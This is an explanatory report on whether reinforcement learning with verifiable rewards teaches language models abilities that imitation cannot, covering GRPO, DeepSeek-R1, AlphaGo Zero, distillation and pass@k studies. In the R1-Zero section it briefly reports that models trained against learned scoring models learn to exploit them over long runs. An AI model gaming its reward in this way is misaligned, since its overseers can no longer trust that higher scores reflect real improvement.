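# Can reinforcement learning teach AI models what imitation cannot, and does it work beyond mathematics?

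## Imitation, reinforcement learning and verifiers

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn by imitation. Developers train them to predict text that people have written, so they can continue a document much as a person would. Since OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, the leading developers have put more and more effort into a further stage of training, reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Most of the early work used mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check the answers.

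Reinforcement learning may produce abilities that imitation could not, or it may only make existing ones more dependable. If it only makes them more dependable, human examples still limit what a model can do. If it produces new abilities, the limit is whatever someone can check, so the speed of checking matters a great deal. A computer can check a sum at once, while a new diet takes years to test. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) argues that imitation leaves a model's performance "capped" by its human examples, and *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) expects superhuman systems to come from learning by experience. These are expectations rather than evidence, but developers have spent heavily on them. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, wrote that in 2025 reinforcement learning took over computing power that laboratories had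 meant for the imitation stage and produced most of the year's progress.

### Learning by imitation

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In next-token prediction, the training program takes a real document, looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed, and adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so as to raise that probability. Over a document with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training maximises

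$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before position $t$. A model with this training and nothing more is a base model.

That sum doesn't measure whether the text is true, so a flawed proof in the training text changes the parameters as much as a sound one. It doesn't measure usefulness either. A base model may have learned a lot of mathematics and still respond to an exam question with three more questions, because that is how exam papers continue.

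Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with the second problem, and partly with the first, by applying the same rule to a smaller set of chosen demonstrations, typically questions with good worked answers. In distillation, a stronger model writes the demonstrations. DeepSeek-AI, for instance, made its small reasoning models by fine-tuning other companies' open models on 800,000 samples generated by its large model R1. The small model learns by imitation, but the large model may have learned the behaviour it demonstrates through reinforcement learning. A distilled model that reasons well is therefore poor evidence that imitating people would have been enough.

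### Learning from scored attempts

This report concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (Lambert and colleagues, 2024) introduced. An older technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scores a model's answers with a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. RLVR replaces that second model with a verifier, a procedure that tests whether the attempt succeeded. Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives two simple examples. In the first, the model must add the primes below 20 and put its final answer in a marked box. A short program extracts that answer and checks only whether it equals 77. In the second, the model must write a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, and the verifier runs the function on a few inputs with known outputs.

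Training then goes round a loop:

1. The trainer picks a prompt, such as a competition problem with a known answer.
2. The model writes several complete attempts, or rollouts. It picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the rollouts differ.
3. The verifier scores each rollout, usually 1 for correct and 0 for wrong.
4. The trainer adjusts the parameters to make correct rollouts more likely and wrong ones less likely, and goes back to step 1 with the altered model.

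Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the goal as an expected reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[r]\right].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is a rollout from the current model, and $r$ is the rollout's score. $J$ is the model's average success rate.

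There is an obstacle to raising it. Gradient training has to work out which way to nudge each parameter, and that calculation cannot pass through a verifier, which just outputs a 0 or a 1. A standard identity, which Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, set out, gets round this:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

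The gradient on the right is the direction that makes rollout $y$ more likely, and it is computed the same way as in next-token prediction. The trainer only has to weight it by the score. The arithmetic is therefore the same whether the verifier compares numbers, runs code or grades an essay, so it also applies outside mathematics. The baseline $b$ is a number that the trainer subtracts from the scores on a prompt. Subtracting it leaves the average direction unchanged and, if $b$ is chosen sensibly, makes the estimate of that direction much less noisy.

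What should the baseline be? The usual method before 2024 trained a second network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate it. Shao, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dropped that network. Their Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and uses the group's average score. Each rollout gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

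$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that, despite this shortcut, GRPO asymptotically performs as well as an algorithm with access to the true value of the baseline, which the second network was there to estimate.

Suppose the model makes 8 rollouts and 2 are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct rollout gets $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The two upward pushes and the six downward ones cancel in total, so the update shifts probability from the wrong rollouts to the right ones. Other splits of 8 give other weights:

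| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalise |

A lone success gets the strongest push upwards, so a rare solution can become common. But dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much weight each prompt gets. Bay and Yearick calculate that, with large groups, a prompt the model solves 5% or 95% of the time gets more than twice the weight of one it solves half the time. Some developers leave the division out for that reason. Bay and Yearick also ran a simulation with 6,000 artificial prompts, each consisting only of an adjustable success probability. The hardest quarter of the prompts reached a 99% success rate with the division and 88% without it. A real language model shares its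 parameters across all prompts, so the simulation is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

Basic GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so a correct answer reinforces the mistakes on the way to it along with the good steps, and only averaging over many rollouts separates them. The standard version also penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference copy, and it uses clipping to limit how much a single round of updates can change any token's probability. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, shows how clipping can hold back unlikely tokens. With the usual limit of 20%, a token at probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. *DAPO* therefore raises the upper limit to 28%, and it also drops the drift penalty.

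Reinforcement learning differs from imitation less than the names suggest. Shao and colleagues fit SFT and GRPO into one equation, in which every training method raises or lowers the log-probability of text, weighted by a coefficient. In SFT, the text comes from a fixed set of demonstrations and the coefficient is always 1. In GRPO, the text comes from the current model and the coefficient, apart from the penalty term, is the advantage, which can be negative.

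Shao and colleagues also tested methods that lie between the two, using a model with 1.3 billion parameters. One method sampled solutions from the model once, at the start, and fine-tuned it on those with correct answers. Another did the same but kept sampling new solutions as the model changed. The two methods performed about equally early in training, but fresh sampling later did clearly better. It helps because, as the model changes, its old attempts become a worse guide to the mistakes it makes now. GRPO, which also makes wrong answers less likely, did better still. However, its rewards in that test came from a trained scoring model, so penalizing wrong answers was not the only difference.

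### When every attempt fails

If all 8 rollouts are wrong, every reward equals the mean. The advantage formula then gives zero divided by zero, which is treated as zero, so the model learns nothing from the prompt. The same happens when all 8 are right, but the missing update hardly matters in that case.

It matters a lot for hard problems. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the chance that a group of 8 contains at least one success is $1 - 0.999^8$, or about 0.8%. A group of 16, the size that DeepSeek-AI used for R1, raises the chance to 1.6%, and the 64 rollouts per question in *DeepSeekMath* raise it to about 6%. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of attempts needed to include both a success and a failure as $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$, where $p$ is the success rate. That comes to 3 attempts at a success rate of one half, about 20 at 5%, and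 1,000 at one in a thousand.

Problems of this kind are common in real training sets. Bay and Yearick studied 215,608 mathematics problems from Big-Math, a collection that records how often Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, solved each problem in 64 attempts. With groups of 8 rollouts, about 44% of the problems would give no signal on a given visit, because the rollouts would be all wrong or all right. With groups of 64, 17% would still give no signal. Bay and Yearick call 11.2% of the problems irreducible, counting both the 4.0% that the model never solved and the 7.2% that it always solved. That term is too strong for the unsolved problems. A problem with a true success rate of 1% goes unsolved in 64 attempts slightly more than half the time, so the model would probably solve some of them given more attempts.

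Trainers have tried several ways around this difficulty. DAPO discards prompts whose rollouts all got the same score and keeps sampling until the batch is full of prompts with mixed scores. Adding this step to an otherwise complete recipe raised a 32-billion-parameter model from 42% to 50% on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition with whole-number answers. But *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that the filter saves computation without helping the model learn from hard prompts. When every prompt gets the same number of rollouts, hard prompts are the most likely to be discarded, and training shifts towards problems of medium difficulty. *Reinforce-Ada* instead gives hard prompts more rollouts, which helps when the success rate is low, but no practical number is enough when the rate is effectively zero.

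So the base model has to be capable already. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Wei says that a model usually learns by imitation first, to get its pass rate above zero, and then from its own attempts, which is how it can beat its teacher. DeepSeek-AI found that reinforcement learning brought no meaningful gain on the AIME for base models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, but large gains from 32 billion upwards. Size may be a proxy for prior knowledge here, since in the same work a 7-billion-parameter base model specialised in mathematics did improve, to 22.3% on the 2024 AIME. Lambert also reports a widespread view that this kind of training became workable only with the leading models from about 2024 onwards.

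A hard problem can still become solvable. All the prompts share one set of parameters, so practice on easier problems can raise the success rate on a harder one until its groups start to contain successes. The dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds abilities is largely about how far this process can go, which is an empirical question. To settle it, researchers need to know what the base model could already do given many tries. They measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

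### Skill transfer and method transfer

People who ask whether reinforcement learning "generalises" beyond mathematics may mean one of two things, and evidence for one is little help in judging the other.

Skill transfer means that training in one field improves the same model in another. If a model practises only competition mathematics and then answers questions of contract law better, something it learned, perhaps a habit of checking each step, has carried over. Lambert writes that gains from RLVR reach some domains that the training did not cover. *DeepSeekMath* reports a very mild case, in which the gain carried over to another language but not to another subject. Its reinforcement learning used only questions related to two English-language sets of mathematics problems, and the model's score on a Chinese mathematics test rose from 84.6% to 88.8%.

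Method transfer means that the same kind of training works in a new field once the field has its own verifier. For example, when unit tests replace the answer check and the same training loop runs on programming problems, the model gets better at programming. No mathematical skill has to carry over. *ReSyn* (2026) runs the loop over many synthetic environments in which each question has its own verifier.

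Whether skills transfer from mathematics to another field is a separate question from whether reinforcement learning works in that field. A model might gain nothing in law from practising mathematics and still learn law very well from a good legal verifier, if anyone could build one. Or practising mathematics might improve its legal reasoning a little, which would be welcome because nobody had to build that verifier. So when a model practises both mathematics and programming and improves at both, that is not evidence of skill transfer. Testing for transfer requires keeping the second field out of training.

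Whether the method transfers to other domains depends almost entirely on the verifier. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei proposes as a law that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei's main evidence is that most of the benchmarks AI has solved were easy to check. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei also notes, benchmarks that are hard to check are less likely to become popular. The update rule still gives the law some support. The verifier's score is the only part of the rule that depends on how good an attempt was, so training doesn't directly improve anything the verifier fails to measure.

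## What imitation cannot supply

Verifiers take work to build, and people have already written down an enormous amount of mathematics, code and argument. Why not imitate more of it, or imitate better examples? The usual answer is that imitation cannot teach everything, but "cannot" may mean at least four things:

- Nobody has ever demonstrated the behaviour, so there is nothing to copy.
- Demonstrations exist, but they show the result and leave out the work behind it.
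- The learner makes mistakes that the demonstrator never made, and ends up in situations that no demonstration covers.
- The demonstrations contain everything necessary, but learning from them would take far too much data or computation.

People often quote evidence for one of these claims in support of another, and they don't all hold up equally well.

### Behaviour that nobody has demonstrated

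The clearest historical case comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes how AlphaGo worked. One neural network first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through reinforcement learning. Another learned to predict who would win from a position, using games that the first network had played against itself. To choose a move, a search program used both networks to explore possible continuations.

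Move 37 of the second game became famous because professional commentators at first suspected a mistake, and it turned out to be very strong. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about 1 in 10,000. A network that copies human players would therefore produce it about once in 10,000 tries, although people often cite it as a move imitation could never have produced. Imitation gave AlphaGo no reason to pick that move over the likelier ones, and the reason came from its search and win predictions.

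AlphaGo still began with human games, but DeepMind (2017) explains that its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from completely random play and learned only by playing against itself. Silver and colleagues also trained a second network of the same design to predict human moves, which allows a fairly direct comparison. The human-trained network was stronger at first, and it remained better at predicting what human professionals would play, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. Predicting expert moves and playing well were different goals, and more accurate imitation would have improved only the predictions.

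A larger version trained for 40 days and 29 million games. Silver and colleagues rated it against earlier programs on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of the time:

| Player | Learned from human games? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | yes, at first | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | yes, at first | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | yes, at first | 4,858 |
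| AlphaGo Zero | no | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | no | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master used the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but also learned from human games and used hand-designed inputs. It lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11, so the human material gave it no lasting advantage. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to favour previously unknown variations.

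AlphaGo Zero learned Go without demonstrations, but Go is unusually well suited to learning this way. The rules determine who won every game, and a player facing a copy of itself wins about half the time, however badly it plays. AlphaGo Zero therefore never had groups of attempts that all failed, the problem that forces a language model to imitate first. Another reason for caution is that AlphaGo Zero relied on search for much of its strength, in training as well as in play, and the language-model training loop described earlier has no such search. Without search, the network was weaker than the 2015 program, as the last row of the table shows.

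### Answers without the working

*DeepSeek-R1* argues against starting with supervised fine-tuning because human solutions often leave out reflection and checking, so a model that copies them may never learn to do either. For example, mathematicians seldom publish the failed attempts that came before a proof, and textbook solutions rarely show the writer noticing a sign error.

DeepSeek-AI tested the idea by training DeepSeek-R1-Zero from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, using reinforcement learning with no prior fine-tuning on demonstrations. A short template instructed the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. One reward checked the final answer or tested the code, and a second, equally weighted, checked that the tags were in place. Neither reward scored the reasoning itself. DeepSeek-AI avoided trained scoring models here because it had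 found that the model being trained learns to exploit them over long runs.

Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The model's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Using the most common answer from 16 attempts at each problem raised the score to 86.7%. On the hardest of the five levels in MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to about 90%.

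The responses also grew longer throughout training, although length was not rewarded. DeepSeek-AI had three experts choose words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found that their count rose five- to sevenfold. Longer responses contain more words of every kind, which weakens this as evidence of more reflection. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. But the trainers doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, and both accuracy and length jumped then, so some of the late change may be due to the higher limit.

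The base model had probably seen some such working before. It learned from ordinary web pages and e-books, and DeepSeek-AI acknowledges that some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. As a control, DeepSeek-AI also trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, because it came out in August 2024, the month before o1. After reinforcement learning, it scored well above the standard instruction-tuned version's 7.9% on the AIME, which makes leaked o1 reasoning an unlikely explanation. The control doesn't rule out human sources, because people correct themselves in forum threads, and some base models show reflective behaviour before any reinforcement learning.

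The working is rare in human text, and ordinary imitation reproduces it about as rarely. This weaker form of the claim holds up well, but the strong form, that no demonstrations of the working exist, looks false. R1-Zero's flaws also fit the weaker form. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and neither of its rewards measured readability.

### Mistakes that no demonstration covers

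A learner driver who has only ever watched good driving has never seen how to get back from the edge of the road. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, turned this worry into a bound. Suppose an imitator errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, as long as it is in the kind of situation that the demonstrator would have reached. If mistakes had no consequences, a task of $T$ steps would bring $T\varepsilon$ of them on average. In the worst case, though, the first mistake leads somewhere unfamiliar and every later step is wrong as well. A first mistake at step $t$ then costs $T - t + 1$ mistakes, and the expected total is at most

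$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T - t + 1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le T^2\varepsilon.$$

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and a task of 100 steps, a model would make 0.1 mistakes on average if its mistakes were independent. The sum allows about 5, and the simpler bound $T^2\varepsilon$ allows 10. Making the task ten times as long multiplies the average number of independent mistakes by ten and the bound by a hundred. Reasoning models write very long responses. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning on a set of 2024 competition problems. Even at an error rate of 1 in 10,000 tokens, the bound would allow mistakes on most of the tokens in a response of that length.

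Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to train over several rounds of interaction. In the best-known later version, the learner acts, and an expert gives the correct action for each situation it reaches. This is still imitation, with no reward, so compounding error is an argument only against imitating a fixed set of recordings. Reinforcement learning also avoids the problem, because its rollouts come from the learner, and when a verifier exists, no expert has to label them.

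Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reply that even recordings can be enough. Let $n$ be the number of demonstrations, $H$ the number of steps, $R$ the largest total reward, $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate models the learner chooses among, and $\delta$ the allowed chance that the guarantee fails. The older analysis, which counts wrong actions one by one, bounds the imitator's shortfall against the expert by something proportional to

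$$\frac{R\,H\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Foster and colleagues instead analyse training on the logarithm of the probability, which is the loss that next-token prediction uses. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove a bound of

$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The factor $H$ disappears because the proof considers the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in an attempt. Until the first departure, the learner is on the expert's path, where the demonstrations apply, so errors cannot compound. If each step earns a reward, $R$ grows with the task's length, and a task ten times as long needs ten times as many demonstrations instead of a hundred times as many. If only the final answer counts, the longer task needs no more demonstrations.

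This is a serious reply because language models use that loss and meet one of the result's main conditions, that the same parameters operate at every step. Under the same assumptions, Foster and colleagues prove that access to a live expert brings no general improvement. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. Results for text generation were similar but less clear.

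Two other conditions are harder to meet. The first is that the expert is deterministic, which human writers are not. For experts who vary, the error can shrink only with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times as many. If each step earns a reward, the quadratic dependence on length can also return. The second condition is that some candidate model matches the expert exactly. A model that has to produce text one token at a time may not be able to match a person who worked on scratch paper and typed up only the result.

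Compounding error remains a practical concern, especially for robots trained from demonstrations, but imitation does not make it inevitable. In text, the problem is largely that training examples leave out the working, including corrections. A language model can't delete a bad step, but it can write "wait" and fix it if its training included enough examples of someone doing so.

### Lessons that cost too much to learn

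The guarantee from Foster and colleagues applies to the model that best fits the demonstrations, but gradient training may not find that model in a reasonable time. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) constructs a small example in which it doesn't.

In the parity task, a model is given 50 bits and must say whether the number of ones is odd or even. Changing any single bit changes the answer, so knowing only some of the bits doesn't help, and the task is extremely hard for neural networks to learn from questions and answers alone. It becomes easy when the examples include the intermediate steps, because the model can learn to go along the row and update a running parity one bit at a time. Tsilivis and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on a mix of examples, 25%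 with these steps and 75% with only the answer.

After about 10 million examples of next-token prediction, the model still scored 50%, no better than chance, on a test in which it always took the most likely next token. A brief period of reinforcement learning, with a reward only for the correct final bit, then took it to 100%. Let $p$ be the share of next-token training examples that included working. The model learned those examples perfectly and learned nothing from the others. When it sampled its answers at random, it wrote out the working with probability $p$ and was right, and otherwise it guessed and was right half the time. Its accuracy was therefore $(1+p)/2$, or 62.5% for $p = 0.25$. The test score was lower because always taking the most likely token led the model to guess without working whenever $p$ was below one third.

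Now keep only the correct attempts and train on those. All the worked answers survive and half the guesses do, so the share with working becomes

$$p' = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

The odds double each round, so a share of 25% becomes 40%, then 57%, then 73%. A share that starts at 1% passes one third after six rounds, but one that starts at zero stays at zero.

The example supports only a limited claim, because correct demonstrations existed and the model had already learned to produce them a quarter of the time. A person who knew which examples were good could have thrown away the short ones and done without reinforcement learning, since next-token prediction succeeded alone when 75% of the examples showed the working. The verifier did that sorting automatically. In a harder test, Tsilivis and colleagues trained models to multiply 7-digit numbers with working shown in only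 10% of examples. None of the three runs learned the long method in the first stage, so reinforcement learning had no long solutions to reinforce.

Checking an answer can also save effort, because it is often easier than producing one. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 takes some searching, but confirming that they are 89 and 97 takes one multiplication. Computer scientists call this difference a generation-verification gap. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that this gap explains a puzzle in training on human preferences.

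Developers who have data on which of two responses people preferred can train a model directly on those choices. Alternatively, they can train a reward model on the choices and use it for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The second method adds no information about what people want, because the reward model learned from the same data. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, both methods produce the same model. It is puzzling, then, that the second works better in practice. In their tests on summarisation, which used the same starting model, data and optimiser for both methods, the second method's win rate was roughly 10 to 12 percentage points higher, as judged by GPT-4o.

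Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely improved the results, which suggests that the extra samples did not help simply by being more numerous. The researchers' preferred explanation is that judging summaries is simpler to learn than writing them, so the same data can train a model to judge better than it can train one to write. In this account, reinforcement learning then uses computation to train the writing model on the judge's scores. One piece of evidence is that reward models, which do the judging, picked out good summaries about as well when they were much smaller than the writing model as larger ones did.

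If this explanation is right, the advantage should also vanish when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. When they limited summaries to two words, which leaves little to compose, the advantage fell to about one point at most. It disappeared when they scored summaries by word overlap with a particular reference summary, since anyone who could judge by that standard would already have the text to write. These are good tests, but they concern preferences, not checked answers. An answer key or a test suite adds information that the demonstrations may lack, so RLVR has a further advantage that this experiment did not measure. The theory also predicts that the gap between the two routes would close with unlimited data, so imitation could catch up if anyone had enough demonstrations.

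### Copying what reinforcement learning found

The strongest evidence for imitation comes from DeepSeek-AI's own work. The company trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B, a base model about a twentieth the size of its own, with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science questions. It trained another copy only to imitate solutions generated by DeepSeek-R1.

| Test | Direct reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 |
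|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Imitation did better in every comparison. It also worked with far less data in an intermediate step of building R1. DeepSeek-AI collected thousands of correct solutions from R1-Zero, had another model and human annotators tidy them up, and fine-tuned the original base model on them. The fine-tuned model scored 59.0% on the AIME before any reinforcement learning of its own. Imitating a few thousand examples thus reproduced most of what R1-Zero had gained over millions of attempts.

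A sceptic could go further and argue that if imitation can pass on any behaviour once it exists, no behaviour is beyond imitation. The sceptic could add that reinforcement learning may itself be a kind of imitation, since its update amounts to next-token prediction on the model's own attempts, weighted by reward. Even AlphaGo Zero fits this description, because its network learned to predict the moves its own search had selected.

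This describes the arithmetic correctly, apart from the penalties on wrong answers, but it leaves out the fact that the model wrote the examples itself. A model that trains on its own unfiltered output learns nothing on average, because a constant reward gives an expected gradient of zero, so what it learns comes from the filter. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, keeping only its correct attempts gives a distribution that differs from the original by $\log_2(1/p)$ bits (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another). That is 3 bits for a problem it solves once in eight attempts, and about 10 bits for one it solves once in a thousand. None of this comes from a human demonstration of the solution.

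The distillation result has the same gap. The 32-billion-parameter model did better by copying R1 than through its own reinforcement learning, but R1 had to be trained first, and the comparison leaves out the cost of that training. DeepSeek-AI concludes that distillation is the economical choice for small models, but that going beyond human ability may still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

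The remaining limit on imitation concerns where a behaviour first comes from. Imitation can spread a method to any number of models, often with less compute than reinforcement learning would need. A model trained by imitation can even produce a new method by accident, since random sampling will sometimes generate text that nobody has written. But next-token prediction provides no way to distinguish a useful new method from the thousands of worthless accidents. The first good example has to come from a person, or from a process that tries things and checks them.

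## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or makes existing ones reliable

A model that scores higher after reinforcement learning may be solving new problems, or it may be reliably solving problems it used to solve only occasionally. Average accuracy rises in either case, so researchers compare pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in $k$ attempts, before and after training.

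With one attempt, pass@k is ordinary accuracy. With a few hundred attempts, it mostly reflects coverage, which is how much probability the model gives to correct solutions before reinforcement learning. Amplification means the model more often produces a solution it could already produce. Capability expansion means the model solves problems that it could not solve before training within any practical number of attempts.

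### How the curves can cross

Suppose a test has 100 problems. The base model solves 50 of them on 30% of attempts, another 20 on only 2%, and the remaining 30 never. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first 50 on 90% of attempts and 10 of the 20 rare ones on 50%, and it never solves the other 40. If a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

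| Attempts per problem | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.4% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| 16 | 55.4% | 60.0% |
| 35 | 60.1% | 60.0% |
| 64 | 64.5% | 60.0% |
| 256 | 69.9% | 60.0% |

Training has more than tripled accuracy, so the trained model is the better choice when only one answer is wanted. With 35 or more attempts per problem, though, the base model solves more problems. On ten problems, the success rate rose from 2% to 50%, which is useful amplification and cuts the average number of attempts needed for a correct solution from 50 to 2. The trained model no longer solves ten others. There is no capability expansion, because the 30 problems that the base model never solved are still unsolved.

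The curves can also hide expansion. A trained model that newly solved 5 of those 30 problems but no longer solved 15 of the rare ones would also end at 60%, so a careful comparison requires checking which problems each model solves.

Researchers don't know a model's true success rate on each problem, so they estimate pass@k from a sample. They draw $n$ attempts at the problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. This is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ include at least one success.

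### The base model catches up

Yue and colleagues ran this comparison on a wide range of open models. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, as well as Llama-3.1-8B, with versions of each trained with GRPO. They used six benchmarks, from grade-school word problems (GSM8K) to the 2024 AIME, and also tested two released models known for strong AIME scores, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. They made similar comparisons for programming models and a model that reads diagrams, but the starting versions of these already had some fine-tuning. In each comparison, both models got the same prompt, without worked examples, and up to 1,024 attempts at each problem.

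The trained models solved more problems with few attempts, but the base models passed them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, which includes many physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. On the AIME, the trained model led by nearly 30 points on the first attempt, but the base model eventually overtook it. Programming and visual problems showed the same pattern.

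The lists of solved problems show the same pattern as the curves. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On one range of LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

A base model could get AIME answers right by luck, since they are whole numbers below 1,000. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model, leaving out one ambiguous case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model. The AIME sample is very small, but it doesn't suggest the base model was mostly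 guessing.

Their controlled experiments are more informative about when coverage shrinks. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
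| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After 150 steps, first-attempt accuracy on new problems had more than doubled, but coverage had changed by only 0.8 points, or about 7 problems. Six algorithms finished between 67.0% and 69.7% at 256 attempts, so coverage at that stage looks about the same as before training. Coverage clearly fell later, when accuracy was still rising quickly on the training problems but only slowly on new ones. By then, at 128 problems per step, the model had gone through its 2,000 training problems about 29 times. Some of this loss may therefore come from training too long on too few problems, which a developer with more problems could avoid.

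Raising the randomness of the trained model's output to match the base model's recovered only a little of the lost coverage. Sampling 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8 also helped slightly, but the base model still had higher coverage.

By contrast, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained by distillation, which means imitating another model's outputs (here DeepSeek-R1's), stayed well above its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can give a model new reasoning patterns and that current reinforcement learning cannot. But R1 itself learned much of its reasoning through reinforcement learning, so the comparison leaves open whether reinforcement learning can produce new patterns.

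### What failed attempts can prove

Wu, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, offer a general reason to expect this limit. The support of a model is the set of responses to which it gives a probability above zero. Reinforcement learning reweights responses that the model itself samples, and an idealised update has the form

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, w(x, y),$$

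where the weight $w$ is larger for responses that earn a reward. If the old probability is zero, the new one is zero too. The model never samples the response, so the verifier never gets to approve it.

Taken literally, the argument excludes almost nothing. A language model gives every token some probability, so with unrestricted sampling its support contains every text that fits in the length limit, including proofs of theorems that nobody has thought of. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even picking tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution, given an astronomically large number of attempts. The argument becomes interesting only with a threshold below which a probability is too small to matter in training.

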